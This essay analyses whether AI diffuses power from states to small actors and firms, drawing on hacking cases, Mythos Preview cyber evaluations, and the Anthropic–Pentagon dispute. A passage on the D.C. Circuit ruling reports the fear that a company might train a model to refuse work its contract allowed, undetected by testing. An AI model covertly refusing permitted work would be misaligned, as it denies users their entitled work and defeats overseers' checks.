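Whether AI has brought small actors closer to states depends partly on how one measures the gap. Suppose a lone hacker could break into one organisation a month and a state agency could break into a hundred. If AI makes the hacker ten times as productive and the agency three times, the hacker can now break into ten a month and the agency three hundred. The agency's advantage has fallen from a hundredfold to thirtyfold, but the difference has grown from 99 break-ins a month to 290. Anthropic's claim about labour and tools concerns the ratio. A defender facing both attackers may care more about the total, which has risen from 101 break-ins a month to 310.

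A state also has more than labour and tools. An agency that steals drone designs can pass them to an army or a weapons factory, and it can combine an official's private messages with other intelligence. A criminal with the same files has to sell them or threaten to publish them. Gartzke argues that an attacker needs other forces to exploit a disruption, and the same is true of stolen files.

The gap between an individual and a weak state may be much smaller. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian notes that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and less able to police it. He thinks that even a fairly small group with AI could cause disproportionate disruption in some of them. The suspected Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. That was a state attacking a weaker state, but criminals now use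 AI for several similar steps.

### How long a developer can hold back a capability

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models, its strongest at the time. The misuse cases therefore understate what AI could do for an attacker with the best model available.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. An attacker must find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

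The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

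In Nye's 2010 account, a barrier kept advanced attacks out of small actors' reach. A model that writes exploits lowers that barrier for anyone allowed to use it. Others have to wait until an open-weight model can do the same.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models that run on a home computer were a year or less behind the best models. That is also a rough upper limit on the lag for open models in general, since the best open model of any size is at least as capable as the best small one. If the same lag holds for exploit writing, a capability seven months ahead of trend would reach home computers within about 19 months, which for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, means by about November 2027. The estimate is crude because nobody has shown that the lag in hacking matches the lag on other measures, and because open developers could stop releasing their models.

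The delay may be shorter for finding software flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large program, but an attacker could run a small model cheaply over a lot of code. Defenders can do the same, and if they repair the flaws during the delay, a model released later will find fewer of them.

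### Lawful gains

Small groups can also gain from AI in lawful work. For example, three mathematicians might get the main idea for a proof from a company's model, then check it and write it up themselves. They could in this way solve a problem that the rest of their field had tried and failed to solve.

But they could check the proof only if they had the kind of training that Active Site's novices lacked in biology. The company could also charge more for its model than they could afford, or refuse them access. The curl maintainers depended on Anthropic in this way. They could use Mythos Preview to inspect their code because Anthropic had chosen to make it available for such work.

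### Doing damage and getting one's way

In Nye's sense, an attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers has power only once somebody does what the attacker wants. A ransom demand is an attempt to bring that about. The hacker of August 2025 demanded as much as $500,000, but the demand doesn't show whether anybody paid. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws, as an honest researcher would, to companies it was also extorting.

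When a victim pays a ransom, the attacker has power, but only over one organisation and one payment. The attacker can stay anonymous, since the victim needs only a believable threat and somewhere to send the money. Forcing a change of policy this way is much harder. A government would want to know who was making the demand and why the attacks would stop if it gave in, and Gartzke's objection about anonymity applies in full.

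AI may supply the skill that Nye thought al-Qaeda lacked for cyberattacks, but it doesn't make a computer failure as frightening as a bomb.

Campaign groups most need power in Nye's sense, because they succeed only when a company or a ministry changes what it does. Neither biology trials with novices nor company reports on AI misuse can show whether AI helps these groups. Keohane and Nye's point about attention gives some reason to doubt that it does. A charity can now draft a thousand letters to a minister as easily as ten, but so can the company it is campaigning against, and the minister has no more time to read them than before.

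## How AI firms and governments have fared against each other

Unlike most hackers and campaign groups, technology companies often have something a government needs and can refuse to supply it. Nye discussed an early case, Google's withdrawal of its search service from mainland China in 2010.

### Google and China

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google had censored results on its Chinese search site since 2006 to comply with local rules. It now said it would stop, and in March it began sending the site's users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

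Google could embarrass the Chinese government by withdrawing its search engine from the mainland, and Nye thought China lost some soft power as a result. But Google could not give people on the mainland an uncensored search engine. The government filtered results from Google's Hong Kong site, and most users already preferred Baidu, a Chinese rival. The government couldn't make Google keep censoring either, because Google earned most of its money elsewhere and could afford to leave.

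The Chinese government's control of access to a large market mattered most among the resources Nye listed for each kind of actor. It let the government decide what kind of search engine people in China could use. Google was free to move across borders, but could only choose whether to supply that search engine itself.

### Rivals or partners

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, went further than Nye. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), he introduced the word "technopolar" for a world in which large technology companies are geopolitical actors in their own right. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay he was summarising, he wrote that states had been the main actors for nearly 400 years and that a handful of firms, including Amazon and Alibaba, now rivalled their influence. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* disputes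 this and treats it as one of many claims that corporations dwarf small countries. The Google case supports the sceptics, since a firm larger than many economies could not change how one government ran its internet.

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer recalls that he once sketched several outcomes of a showdown between governments and technology companies. In one, companies displaced governments as rulers of the digital world, and in another, states took back control of a fragmented internet. By 2025 his focus had changed, and the subtitle of his newer essay, *The Technopolar Paradox*, warns of a "frightening fusion" of state and corporate power. The essay opens with Ukraine in February 2022, when Russian attacks threatened to cut off the army's communications and Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied satellite internet. Later that year, Musk refused a Ukrainian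 request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

The fusion of firms and governments makes it harder to tell whether power has left the state. Musk refused Ukraine's request over Crimea, and Ukraine could not overrule him. The US government might have been able to, because a firm that can refuse a small country at war may have much less freedom with its own government.

Todorović and Šljivančanin (2026), in *Power Diffusion as the Third Dimension of Complex Interdependence*, apply Keohane and Nye's ideas directly to an AI company. They define power diffusion more loosely than Nye did, as the spread of influence among many levels of government and private actors. This lets them include the state of California, which in Nye's terms is a government. Their other case is OpenAI. It has no legal authority over anyone, but they argue that it sets norms for the industry through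 its expertise, reputation and control over who may use its models, sometimes before governments can react.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin and comes largely from OpenAI's own web pages. Todorović and Šljivančanin cite limits on how many requests a customer may send, but these mainly keep the service from overloading. They also note that OpenAI commented on drafts of the European Union's AI Act and contributed to its code of practice for general-purpose models, but many organisations comment on draft laws. To show that OpenAI had power over the Act, Todorović and Šljivančanin would need to identify a rule that changed because of what OpenAI wrote.

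Todorović and Šljivančanin concede that diffusion may coexist with concentration, and that OpenAI depends on Microsoft for money and infrastructure. They also quote OpenAI's offer to help allied countries build AI "on rails led by the United States". A company that makes this offer is extending its government's influence along with its own, which is closer to Bremmer's fusion than to Nye's diffusion.

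### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is better evidence, because each side wanted something specific from the other. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

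Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to change a model or shut it down after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception.

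On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

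Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to do business with Anthropic, though he also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI. Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the agreement's safeguards as apparently similar to the ones Anthropic had wanted, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that a news site published.

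The Pentagon relied on two separate laws for its designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures later that month, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

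By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

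The courts applied different laws and also disagreed about what a supplier could do. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion in Washington, thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. A company could do this in training, before delivery, so its lack of access afterward would not prevent it. Testing might detect it, but only if the tests happened to cover the situations in which the model would refuse.

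On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also settle the matter for future disputes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a provision in a defence bill, still pending that July, that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

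Neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions and had to turn to another supplier, while Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled its product, but the government's control of a large market made refusing expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared that the government's full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

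The court rulings make it hard to say whether the firm or the state came out ahead. Nye listed legal action as a weakness of companies, but Anthropic used it against a government. A judge in California protected the company, though courts are also part of the state, and another court took some of that protection away. If Alais is right about OpenAI's contract, Anthropic's two limits also partly survived its exclusion, which would be better evidence of a firm setting norms than anything in Todorović and Šljivančanin's paper. But Alais considers such protections improvised. They rest on separate deals made by two chief executives, and nobody independent checks that either side keeps to them.

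### Who could use Mythos Preview

While fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic made a security decision that one might have expected from a government. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic decided who could use its Mythos model, when, and for what purpose. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access, and later extended access to government partners. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports from around the same time, cited by Lin, said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk six weeks earlier.

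Anthropic's control of code and products decided this case. In the 1970s the American government decided who could see its detailed satellite pictures, because it had paid for the satellites. In 2026 a company had paid for the capability, and officials were among those who wanted access. Organisations that Anthropic left out had to defend themselves with weaker tools and had no vote or formal appeal. This is diffusion of power in Nye's sense, although the power went to a single firm.

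A firm's power to decide who can use its models is temporary, because rivals and eventually open-weight models catch up. It also depends on the government's tolerance. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine* that the Trump administration restricted access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI accepted a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6. She treats these as signs that states are reasserting control, and warns that governments can no longer assume that frontier models will be available worldwide. If the US government decides which foreign countries get a model, the firm's control over access becomes a source of American power over other states.

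### Who pays for AI and who owns the computers

Governments have to bargain with these firms partly because the firms, rather than governments, built the technology. Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where governments took the lead in funding. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the government figure excludes military research and the private figure covers more than research. Even so, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was small compared with private investment.

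Ownership of compute has also shifted toward companies. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on about 500 AI supercomputers, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80%. The United States had roughly three quarters of the total and China about 15%. These figures are rough, since the data covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since.

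These shares overlap because most of the compute that counts as American also belongs to companies. A firm decides what its computers run day to day, but the government of the country where they are located can tax or regulate them, or cut off the supply of chips. The companies' 80% share suggests that governments depend on firms, and the American share of three quarters suggests that the US government has far more legal authority over those firms than any other government. Neither figure shows who would win a dispute. The Pentagon had built far less AI than Anthropic but could still threaten billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue.

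The disputes are too few to measure the overall balance between firms and governments, and they are not typical, because they became public only when a company refused, and companies that comply seldom make news. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If so, there may be many agreements on the government's terms for each refusal that reaches a court. Officials may also quietly drop a demand when a company objects, which would leave no lawsuit.

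### China, where a firm can hardly refuse

Many of China's leading AI developers are private companies too, but the Communist Party can direct them in ways that an American president cannot. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. The listing was to raise at least $34 billion and would have been the largest ever. The following April the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Anthropic also faced government measures after criticising officials in public, but within a month a judge had blocked them, whereas Ma could not expect any court to overrule the Party.

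The Chinese state also regulates what models may produce. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values". Anthropic, by contrast, could keep its own rules for Claude over the Pentagon's objections, although it faced consequences for doing so. In China, the government's power of coercion, one of the resources in Nye's table, decides such matters. Much of the power a Chinese company gains by building a better model is therefore available to the state, so it makes more sense to count China's progress in AI as a power transition than as diffusion.

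Chinese firms still have some leverage, because the Party needs them to compete with the United States. The crackdown on technology companies frightened investors, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a meeting at which he encouraged private business. This leverage may get a company lighter regulation or a more sympathetic hearing, but it did not save Ma's listing.
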